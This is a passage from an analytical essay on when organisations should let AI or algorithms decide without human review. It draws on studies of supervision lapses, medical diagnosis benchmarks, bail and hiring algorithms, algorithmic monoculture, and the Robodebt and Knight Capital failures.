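In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) varied how much authority an AI appeared to have. They gave managers identical documents containing errors and said the author was an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee. The managers had to approve the work in every case. Across the whole sample, the label made no clear difference. But managers whose firms already listed AI agents on their organisation charts caught 16 per cent fewer errors when the author was labelled an "AI employee" rather than an "AI tool", and asked for further review 44 per cent more often. They seem to have passed the checking to somebody else. This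 result is preliminary and comes from a subgroup of about a quarter of the managers, so it needs repeating.

People may direct their effort differently when an AI has authority to judge their work. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) ran an online experiment in which some workers knew that an AI would evaluate them and others expected a person. Those with the AI evaluator produced more, but the quality was lower for a given quantity, whether people or a language model graded it. They also used outside tools more, though this doesn't appear to explain the difference. Athey and colleagues' model represents effort as a single number, e, so it can't represent workers who do more and take less care.

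Giving people full rights to override an algorithm can also make performance worse, according to evidence from smart vending in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026).

People who supervise AI agents give similar accounts of how their attention slips. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described skimming summaries, approving commands without examining them, and doing other things while the agent worked. Some did this deliberately when little was at stake. Others noticed only afterwards, and one said they might not realise they were doing it when busy. Another recalled that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist, and that this "snapped me out of it". This fits the idea that unreliable AI keeps people alert, but the accounts are participants' recollections, and nobody measured how long the alertness lasted.

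The model also assumes that the human subordinate knows E. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that when workers misjudge the AI's ability, their mistake helps determine whether a more capable AI improves the joint result. Workers may check too much if they still picture last year's model, or too little if a fluent demonstration has impressed them.

### When the AI is nearly always right

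In the worked example, the organisation would get 1 if people kept trying as hard as they do without AI. The loss from reduced effort under AI authority is therefore E(1 − E), which is 0.25 at E = 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9 and about 0.01 at 0.99. When the AI rarely fails, people have little left to contribute, so their reduced effort hardly matters.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate how far this has already happened in fact-checking. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, classified 86.4 per cent of the statements correctly with web access, compared with 73.3 per cent for the GPT-4o version in the experiment. If people made every decision after seeing its estimate, accuracy would fall to 83.0 per cent. The best arrangement would still send people about 14 per cent of the statements, but it would be only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. These predictions assume that people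 would respond to the new model's estimates as participants responded to GPT-4o's in 2024.

This may not apply to every decision, because in Athey and colleagues' model an AI that can't find the right choice leaves the decision open, so the organisation only misses an opportunity. Real systems sometimes act on a wrong answer without flagging any uncertainty. Suppose a right choice gains 1, a wrong one loses 200, and an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time acts without supervision. The organisation then gets an average of 0.99 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01 per decision. A careful person would be very valuable here, but would have to stay alert through about 99 correct decisions for every wrong one.

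## The argument that authority should follow accuracy

If an algorithm is right more often than the people who do the same job, a firm that lets the people decide is choosing to make more mistakes. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who shared the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, was blunt about this in 2018: "You should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible." The management scholars Felin and Holweg, in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), quote the remark in order to disagree with it. The argument behind it has three premises:

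1. On some class of decisions, the algorithm is more accurate than people.
2. Accuracy on those decisions measures what the organisation actually wants.
3. Human review doesn't improve the algorithm's decisions enough to repay its cost.

If all three are true, the organisation should let the algorithm make those decisions without anyone's approval.

The argument has to be judged separately for each class of decisions. A firm might accept it for refunds under £50 and reject it for choosing a new warehouse. Showing who decides better also doesn't settle who is entitled to decide.

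### Is the algorithm more accurate than people?

Some of the widest gaps in accuracy between AI and people come from medicine. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients by asking questions and ordering tests. It correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors scored 36 per cent with textbooks and online references and 22 per cent without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 per cent and doctors 47 per cent.

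All of these cases were simulations. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the same benchmark, explains how the hard ones work. The doctor or AI reads a few lines about the patient and then asks for more, and a language model with the full case file supplies the answers. If the file has no result for a test, the model makes up a plausible one. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. An ordinary AI model suspected an antibiotic, ordered brain scans and got the diagnosis wrong, at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right for $795.

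The journal chooses its cases because they are difficult and instructive, so none of the patients is healthy or has something harmless. A benchmark like this can't measure how often a system would find a disease that isn't there, which matters a great deal in ordinary practice. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a serious disease, and a system detects 90 of them but raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of the rest. It would raise 495 false alarms, and only 15 per cent of the patients it flagged would have the disease.

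The doctors were also generalists working alone, who would normally send a difficult patient to a specialist. Examining the patient and writing down what matters is a large part of a doctor's job, and somebody had already done it. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors.

Researchers at Harvard Medical School and the same hospital have already tested an older model, OpenAI's o1, on the records of real emergency patients, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). When patients first arrived, o1 gave an exact or close diagnosis in 67.1 per cent of 76 cases and doctors did in 55.3 per cent, a difference of nine patients. These figures come from *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), which lists eight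 comparisons published between 2024 and 2026. AI beat doctors in all eight. But o1's lead was much smaller with real patients than on written questions about managing a patient's care, where it scored 89 per cent and doctors 34. The lead with real patients also shrank to between 2 and 10 per cent later in their care, when both o1 and the doctors had more information, according to R&D World.

An imperfect algorithm is still worth using if it decides more accurately than the people who would otherwise decide. In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, a debate by Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues (2026), Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School gives the example of experienced German dentists reading X-rays. They had a false-positive rate of about 31 per cent and missed about 49 per cent of the real problems.

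An algorithm can be more accurate than people overall but less accurate on some types of case. Suppose a retailer's refund program is right on 96 per cent of 950 ordinary claims but only 60 per cent of 50 claims about newly launched products, while clerks are right on 90 per cent of both. The program would get 942 of the 1,000 claims right and the clerks 900. If clerks decided the 50 new-product claims and the program decided the rest, the total would rise to 957. The retailer therefore needs to compare accuracy on each type of claim as well as overall.

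### Accurate about what?

To measure accuracy, an organisation needs a right answer to compare each decision with. Often it can't observe the outcome it wants, or would have to wait years to do so. It then uses a proxy objective, a substitute that is easier to measure.

The refund desk aims to keep honest customers and stop paying dishonest ones, but its records don't show which customers were honest. If it trains a program on the clerks' past decisions, a score of 97 per cent means that the program agrees with the clerks 97 per cent of the time, and agreeing with a mistaken decision counts as correct. If it trains the program on claims that investigators proved false, the program learns to recognise the frauds that investigators catch. A fraudster who fooled the investigators is recorded as an honest customer, so the program is scored as correct when it approves the claim.

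In the debate on strategy, Mari Sako of Oxford borrows a distinction from the economist Daron Acemoglu between tasks that are easy and hard for AI to learn. Easy tasks, such as answering an exam question, have a simple link between an action and a reliable, observable outcome. In hard tasks, such as advising a client, the right action depends on many circumstances, and nobody may know what leads to success. Being able to measure the outcome is therefore an important condition for delegating a decision to an algorithm, and an AI's high test score may show only that somebody replaced a hard task with an easy one.

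### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even a good measure may be available for only some decisions. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications and approves 600, of which 5 per cent default. A new algorithm would also approve 100 of the 400 people whom the bank refused. Their application forms resemble those of the borrowers it accepted, so the algorithm's designers expect five defaults. But loan officers met these applicants and may have refused them for reasons that aren't on the form. If 30 per cent of them would default, the bank will lose money on 30 loans instead of five. The bank can't tell from its records which figure is right, because it never lent to these people. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

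*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) is the classic attempt to get round this problem. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied bail hearings in New York City between 2008 and 2013, where judges decided whether each defendant would wait for trial at home or in jail. Nobody could know whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court, but some judges were more lenient than others, and the courts assigned cases to them more or less at random.

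Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The algorithm picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The researchers know how the other 80 behaved, because those people went free. They can compare this group with the 80 whom the strict judge released, without guessing what any jailed defendant would have done.

In citywide simulations, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people than the judges did, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime. The study counted missing a court date as crime. These figures required assumptions about defendants who had been jailed, but the comparison of lenient and strict judges also favoured the algorithm.

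The judges might still have been pursuing other aims. New York law required them to consider only whether defendants would return to court, but a judge might also worry about violence or about a defendant losing a job. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several other aims, including less violent crime and smaller racial disparities, and found that the algorithm could improve on the judges' results for these too. They couldn't check everything a judge might reasonably care about.

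Most firms don't have lenient and strict judges who receive cases at random. The bank could create a similar test by lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. It would lose money on some of these loans, but it would learn whether its algorithm is right about these applicants. This kind of test isn't an option when a wrong approval could kill someone.

### Does human review repay its cost?

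A reviewer can correct the algorithm's mistakes and can also replace its right decisions with wrong ones. Let w be the share of the algorithm's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and r the share of right decisions that the reviewer spoils. If each mistake costs L and each review costs k, review is worthwhile when

[w × c − (1 − w) × r] × L > k

Suppose a refund program is wrong on 10 per cent of claims, and a clerk who reviews every claim corrects 40 per cent of its mistakes but wrongly overturns 3 per cent of its correct decisions. In 1,000 claims, the clerk corrects 40 mistakes and makes 27 new ones, leaving 13 fewer mistakes overall. If each review costs £1, the retailer pays about £77 for each mistake prevented, which is too much for a £40 kettle but could be worthwhile for a £2,000 sofa.

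Now suppose a better program is wrong on only 2 per cent of claims, and the clerk works as before. The clerk corrects eight mistakes but makes about 29 new ones, so the retailer pays £1,000 and ends up with about 21 more mistakes than if it had used the program alone.

Evidence from hiring seems to support this argument. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could overrule it, for example by hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available. With the test in place, new workers stayed about 15 per cent longer. But among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who more often overruled the test hired people who left sooner.

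The managers might have been looking for something other than loyalty, in which case length of stay would be a poor measure of how well they chose. Hoffman and colleagues considered this but found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive workers. The result concerns averages, so some of the exceptions may have been excellent choices.

In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. They measured the differences using Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two groups as a number of standard deviations. On average, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

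*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) emphasises that the result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat them by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. In one experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent, figures that *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) also uses. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent.

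The premises tend to be true together, which strengthens the argument. Human review adds most where people are more accurate than the algorithm, and a firm would have little reason to let the algorithm decide there.

Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. AI agents did nearly all of the searching, reading and data collection. The pattern was much the same. People working with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70 per cent of people working alone, but only about 36 per cent of performances by whichever was better alone.

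The second comparison is much less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a measure of how well the AI did by itself. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight experiments with unusual results, the loss fell from 0.35 to 0.20. The experiments also differed so much that an average is a poor guide to any particular job.

Three medical trials listed in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* show how wide the range can be. The last column gives the share of the AI's lead that doctors gained by using it.

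| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of lead gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Choosing how to manage a patient's care | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Listing ten possible diagnoses for a hard case | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |

Keeping doctors in charge lost nearly all of the AI's advantage in the first trial but almost none in the trial on managing care, so the only reason to remove the doctors there would be to save their time. These trials used GPT-4 and a version of Google's PaLM 2, and newer models have long surpassed both.

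Teams of people and AI sometimes beat the best AI alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), such teams answered 81.7 per cent of quiz questions correctly. People alone answered little more than a third correctly, and relying on the best AI in each team would have produced about three-quarters. Only 7.7 per cent of final answers differed from what both AIs had said, so the teams' advantage rarely came from people trusting their own knowledge over the AIs'. People probably helped mainly by recognising which answer was right.

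Workers in *Barriers to AI Adoption* had an AI that was right 85 per cent of the time. None of them could match its accuracy alone, but some beat it after seeing its recommendations. When other people could see how much the workers relied on the AI, about a quarter of these successes disappeared. So a reviewer's usefulness depends partly on how the firm treats reviewers, and if a firm finds its reviewers useless, its own practices may be the reason.

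Organisations could also split the work between people and AI instead of having a person review everything. In the 2026 analysis, combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better than other combinations. Splitting the work may not be the cause, because the experiments that did so could differ from the rest in other ways.

### When a person knows something the algorithm doesn't

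An override is worthwhile if a person has information that the program lacks and that is strong enough to change the decision. Suppose again that the refund desk refuses a claim only if the chance that it is false is above 75 per cent. The program puts the chance for this claim at 30 per cent, but the customer's story kept changing when the clerk spoke to them on the phone. To justify refusing the claim, the changing story would have to raise the chance from 30 to above 75 per cent.

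It helps to write the chances as odds. A 30 per cent chance is odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43, and a 75 per cent chance is odds of 3. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (how often liars behave this way / how often honest people do)

To get from 0.43 to 3, the last term has to be 7, so the clerk should refuse only if liars change their story at least seven times as often as honest customers do. If the program had put the chance at 5 per cent, the term would have to be 57. A changing story probably isn't that informative, since honest people get confused too. A photograph of the same broken kettle from another customer's claim might be informative enough.

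The calculation works only if the program didn't already have the clerk's information. If its inputs had included a transcript of the call, its 30 per cent would already reflect the changing story, and the clerk would be counting the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this mistake correlation neglect. In its model, when a person and an AI have largely the same information, the mistake does so much damage that the best choice is always to have one of them decide alone, rather than have the person decide with the AI's help.

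Agarwal and colleagues (2023), cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, even though both were based on the same scan.

People can also be wrong about how useful their private information is. Judges in the bail study could see defendants in court, while the algorithm had only their records. To find out whether this helped, Kleinberg and colleagues built a second model that predicted what judges would usually decide for a defendant with a given record. The model did better than the judges. When judges departed from their usual practice, perhaps because of a defendant's manner, they mostly made worse decisions.

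Where it is safe, a firm can test whether managers' overrides improve decisions. When a manager wants to overrule the hiring test, for instance, the firm could decide at random whether the override stands, then compare how the two groups of new workers turn out. If the overrides produce better hires, the firm should ask the managers what they noticed. Anything they can write down, such as an applicant's reason for leaving the last job, can be added to the data for the algorithm to use. Overrides remain valuable for facts too rare or too new for anyone to have recorded.

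### Can AI go beyond its data?

Felin and Holweg object more fundamentally that the information an organisation needs may not exist yet. They argue that AI predicts from data about the past, while people form theories about what causes what and act on them to produce new data. To do this, someone must believe something that the available data don't support, which Felin and Holweg call a "data-belief asymmetry".

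Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. By 1900 there was plenty of data on powered flying machines, nearly all of it from failed attempts. The Wright brothers believed that control was the real difficulty, and they built gliders and a wind tunnel to investigate. A forecaster who looked only at past attempts would probably have advised them not to try.

Felin and Holweg also point out that people and AI learn language very differently. In early 2024, a large model was trained on about 13 trillion tokens. A child hears some 36.5 million words by the age of five, about 350,000 times fewer. This is good evidence that children learn in a different way, but it doesn't rule out that the AI's way can lead to something new.

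In the 2026 debate, Felin imagines a language model trained on everything written by 1633, when the Church put Galileo on trial. Asked whether the Earth goes round the Sun, it would answer no. Researchers in Zurich have trained models only on texts written before cutoff dates such as 1913, and Felin says these also reproduce the dominant beliefs of their time. However, the Zurich models are small, and most educated people in 1633 would also have answered no, so it would be fairer to ask whether the best AI can do what the best people do.

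In mathematics and computer science, AI models can now do more than repeat orthodox opinion. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about points on a plane, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams published in October based on a proof by an Anthropic model, refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. Both results contradicted what experts had written.

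Felin argues in the debate that recombining old ideas without a theory of which combinations matter risks becoming brute-force search. That doesn't fit these results well either. Another AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, and the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. Felin and Holweg's objection has failed as a general claim about what AI can do.

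More of it remains for business strategy. A mathematician can check a proof no matter who wrote it, but nobody can check a plan to enter the Brazilian market until years after the firm has tried it. Felipe Csaszar, who argues in the debate that AI can do strategy, agrees that this is the main obstacle. He wants researchers to build tests that AI could learn from, such as predicting how share prices will react to a company's announcement or whether a new product will succeed.

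Csaszar also cites a 2024 experiment in which experienced investors rated business plans written by a language model above plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up programme. But a high rating may be a poor proxy for business success. Felin cites Gius (2025), who found that start-ups did best when judges disagreed about them. If every judge rather likes a plan, several competitors may already have thought of it.

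The selective labels problem is also extreme in strategy. A firm that enters Brazil never finds out what would have happened if it had entered Mexico instead, and nobody assigns similar firms to the two countries at random.

Evidence from venture capital suggests that predicting from past data can mislead investors. Bonelli (2025), also cited by Felin, found that investors who adopted machine-learning tools chose more companies that resembled past successes. They became better at predicting ordinary results but less likely to back the unusual companies that became huge successes. Suppose one investor puts £1 million into each of ten familiar companies, and six double in value while the rest fail. Another invests the same amount in each of ten unusual ones, of which nine fail and one grows fiftyfold. The first investor is right six times as often but ends up with £12 million, while the second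 has £50 million.

This problem comes partly from the target the investors gave their tools, and a better target might reduce it. The tools were also much simpler than today's AI agents, which can propose a theory and design an experiment to test it. Lakhani adds that most innovation recombines existing knowledge anyway, and that even the Wright brothers drew on 30 years of earlier research.

Creating new data about a business, though, means spending money and putting real customers at risk, which an AI agent can do only if the firm gives it the authority. The firm could start with small experiments, such as letting an agent vary delivery charges for 1 per cent of customers and see within a week what they buy. The agent can build up a record in these experiments, and the argument from accuracy then applies as it does to refunds. For a decision that a company makes once in a decade, such as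 buying its largest rival, there is no such record to show that the algorithm is more accurate, and usually none to show that the chief executive is accurate.

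## Repeated errors and lost skills

The argument from accuracy is based on comparing how often people and algorithms make mistakes. Two organisations with the same error rate can face very different risks if one makes its mistakes a few at a time and the other makes them all on the same day. An organisation that has used an algorithm for some years may also have nobody left who could do the work without it.

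### One fault in every decision

Suppose a retailer decides 10,000 refund claims a day and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. If the mistakes are independent of each other, it should expect 200 a day. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number usually strays from its average, is

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

so nearly every day brings between 160 and 240 mistakes. Now suppose the program is usually perfect, but each day there is a 2 per cent chance that a fault spoils every decision. The expected number is still 200, but the standard deviation is

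10,000 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = 1,400

If each mistake costs £40, the retailer with independent mistakes loses about £8,000 every day. The retailer with the shared fault loses nothing on most days and £400,000 about once every 50 days. The average loss is the same, but only the retailer with the shared fault needs £400,000 in reserve.

Most real systems fall somewhere in between. If the errors in any two decisions have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation for N decisions with error rate p is

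√(N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ))

With ρ at only 0.01, it rises from 14 to 141. A correlation that small would be almost impossible to notice by comparing a few decisions.

Testing also works less well against shared faults. If the retailer tries its program on 1,000 old claims, it should find about 20 independent mistakes and can estimate the error rate from them. A fault that appears only after a software update or with a new kind of product might produce no mistakes in the test. Clerks can share faults too, for instance by using the same misprinted handbook, but one of them may well question the handbook.

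### Many organisations, one model

The same problem can spread beyond a single firm when many organisations use the same algorithm for a type of decision, which is called algorithmic monoculture. This happens partly because few organisations can afford to build their own systems, according to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023).

A shared algorithm can do harm even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces and nothing unusual happens, as Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). A small example shows how. Two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is excellent, and chance decides which firm chooses first. A recruiter picks the excellent applicant 60 per cent of the time from three people and 70 per cent of the time from two. An algorithm ranks the excellent applicant first 75 per cent of the time, second 8 per cent and last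 17 per cent. A firm's chance of hiring the excellent applicant is then:

| | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a recruiter | 44% | 39% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 53% | 42% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. But if both firms use it, the excellent applicant gets a job only 83 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent if both use recruiters. When the algorithm ranks this applicant last, both firms miss them, whereas a second recruiter may correct the first one's mistake. The applicant's chance of getting a job is highest, at 92 per cent, when one firm uses a recruiter and the other uses the algorithm.

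Firms can share faults without buying the same product. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) tested what happens when decision-makers' systems share components. Sharing training data reliably led to the same people receiving bad outcomes from every system. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that firms adapt to their own uses, had mixed effects, depending on how each firm adapted it.

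In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) respond to the common worry that a shared algorithm locks some people out entirely, which they think is overstated. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm, and someone whom one firm ranks second may be the next firm's first choice. This is a good reply for jobs, since their number is roughly fixed, but it is less reassuring for loans or refunds, where every firm could refuse the same honest customer without accepting anyone else.

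Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that several different algorithms contain more information than one. A single algorithm also tends to favour familiar kinds of applicant, so firms learn little about unfamiliar ones. In principle, firms could solve the information problem by combining their algorithms into one, but it is unclear whether this is practical. According to research that *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises, many tasks have several models that are equally accurate but disagree about individuals, so firms may be able to use different models without losing accuracy.

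### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied one bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people. The Department of Human Services wanted to recover money from benefit recipients who had under-reported their earnings. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office had annual figures from employers. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the department's software spread the annual figure evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the result with what each person had reported.

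This works for someone with a steady wage. But someone else might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose the job, and truthfully report no income for the next 13 fortnights on benefits. Their income for the year would be A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would treat them as having A$1,000 of unreported income in each fortnight on benefits, and the department would demand money back unless they could show otherwise.

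Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined each file and could ask employers for information. They reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies for each year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, published by a campaign group. The department wanted the new scheme to involve people as little as possible. The scheme covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three years, about 14 times as many as the officers had reviewed for those years. It reached this scale partly by passing the work to recipients, who had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier.

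The department had early evidence that the rule was wrong. Results from a pilot suggested that 60 per cent of the planned interventions would lead to probably inaccurate debts. Employees also complained, and one told a journalist that staff weren't allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied. Senior managers judged the scheme by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, and on those measures it was doing very well.

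Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging. The department paused the scheme in January 2017 after heavy public criticism. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, investigated and concluded that the scheme complied with the law, so the department restarted it. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled another department while preparing the proposal, and another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

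The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019. It repaid A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. Some people had gone without food, and some had died by suicide. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In June 2026 a court approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, bringing the government's cost to more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

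### Knight Capital

Robodebt went on for more than four years, but a fault at the American stockbroker Knight Capital caused its damage in 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, described the fault in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight used a program to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. In July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, which still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. This function had once counted the shares bought or sold so that it could stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere without testing whether the old function still worked. The new code reused the signal that had once switched the old function on.

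When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server received that signal and began sending orders without stopping. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. It eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

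People had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but the emails weren't designed as warnings and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw huge positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders. While looking for the cause, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which switched on the old function there too and made the problem worse.

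### What carries over to AI

Neither system used AI. Robodebt relied on simple division, and Knight's program followed instructions that its programmers had written years before. But an organisation that replaces many decision-makers with copies of one AI system also copies that system's faults, and the copies can repeat the resulting errors faster than people can find the cause. An update to a popular language model could introduce a fault into thousands of firms on the same day, whereas Knight's fault started in one.

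An AI agent might avoid such crude mistakes. It could detect that an order for 100 shares had already gone through, or infer that a person with no wages for half the year had lost their job. But its faults may be harder to describe. Robodebt's mistake can be stated in one sentence, and anyone who knew the rule could work out whom it would harm. If a language model is slightly less likely to accept a customer's claim when it is written in clumsy English, no single refusal looks wrong, and the retailer will find the pattern only by comparing groups of customers. A second AI model might also miss it, since the nine AI judges Kohli studied tended to make the same mistakes.

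The usual reply is that one shared fault is easier to find and fix than thousands of individual ones. Hedden and Raghavan make this point about discrimination, which is easier to trace when every result comes from one algorithm's ranking. At the refund desk, if one fault spoils every claim, a supervisor who reads 50 claims will find 50 mistakes, and a single correction will fix the problem for all future customers. With a hundred clerks who each have their own bad habits, the supervisor finds one mistake in 50 claims and has to retrain the clerks one by one.

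Robodebt partly supports this reply. Because every bad debt came from the same rule, the government could identify the people affected and cancel their debts together. Finding 381,000 people whom individual officers had wronged for different reasons would have been much harder. But the government took more than four years to do this, because senior people preferred not to act on the fault even after it was found. The Royal Commission (2023) recommended publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them.

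The harm from a shared fault depends on how many decisions the software makes before it is stopped. If the retailer audits its 10,000 daily claims once a week, a fault could affect 70,000 claims between audits. If the software stops automatically once refunds exceed the normal amount by £4,000, the same fault lets through about 100 claims that should have been refused. Knight had no such limit on its order program. A year earlier, leftover test data had cost the firm nearly $7.5 million, and it had fixed only that problem.

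### Taking a decision back

When an organisation stops using faulty software, somebody still has to make the decisions. A delegation is reversible if people could take the decision back and make it about as well as before. An organisation can always formally withdraw an algorithm's authority, but it may lack the people or the skill to make the decisions itself.

Suppose the retailer with 10,000 claims a day has kept only one clerk, who can decide 100. If it switches off its program, it needs another 99 clerks, even if the remaining one is as good as ever, and finding and training them could take months. Returning to older software might be quicker, but Knight's attempt shows that this can be dangerous if nobody has tested the old version recently.

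The best-known evidence that people lose skills when they work with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now point out possible growths during the examination. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced such software. The review *Augmentation or erosion* reports that the 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the change and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards.

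That is 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma in every 1,000, which is a serious loss if AI caused it. The study can't show that it did, because it compared two three-month periods, and the patients or the season might have differed between them. The drop could also plausibly be as small as 1.6 percentage points or as large as 10.5.

A newer trial in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

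| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear change between the first and last periods in either group. The margin of error for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, so their result doesn't entirely contradict the Polish study. These doctors also found no more growths with the software than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it.

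Training with AI might even improve doctors' skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who learned with detection software later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally, although the study included only six doctors. Together, the three studies suggest that skill loss is possible but far from inevitable.

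The evidence on writing and office work is less direct. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) describes a study of 666 people by Gerlich (2025), in which heavy users of AI tools did worse on critical thinking. This could be because people who find such thinking difficult use AI more. The same paper describes an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), in which people who had been writing with a language model later wrote without it. They did worse than people who had never used one.

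In a 2023 experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI users did worse than a control group on problems beyond the AI's ability. The consultants still had the AI when they made their mistakes, so they may have trusted it too much without having lost any skill, although the result is often taken as a sign of fading skill. To measure lost skill in an office, a firm would have to take the AI away for a while, as the Norwegian trial did.

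Firms can also lose skill without any employee becoming less skilled. If a retailer stops hiring junior clerks, nobody is learning to become the experienced clerks it will want in ten years. The fall in junior hiring at firms that adopted AI may therefore matter more for reversibility than anything that happens to current employees.

### Cognitive debt

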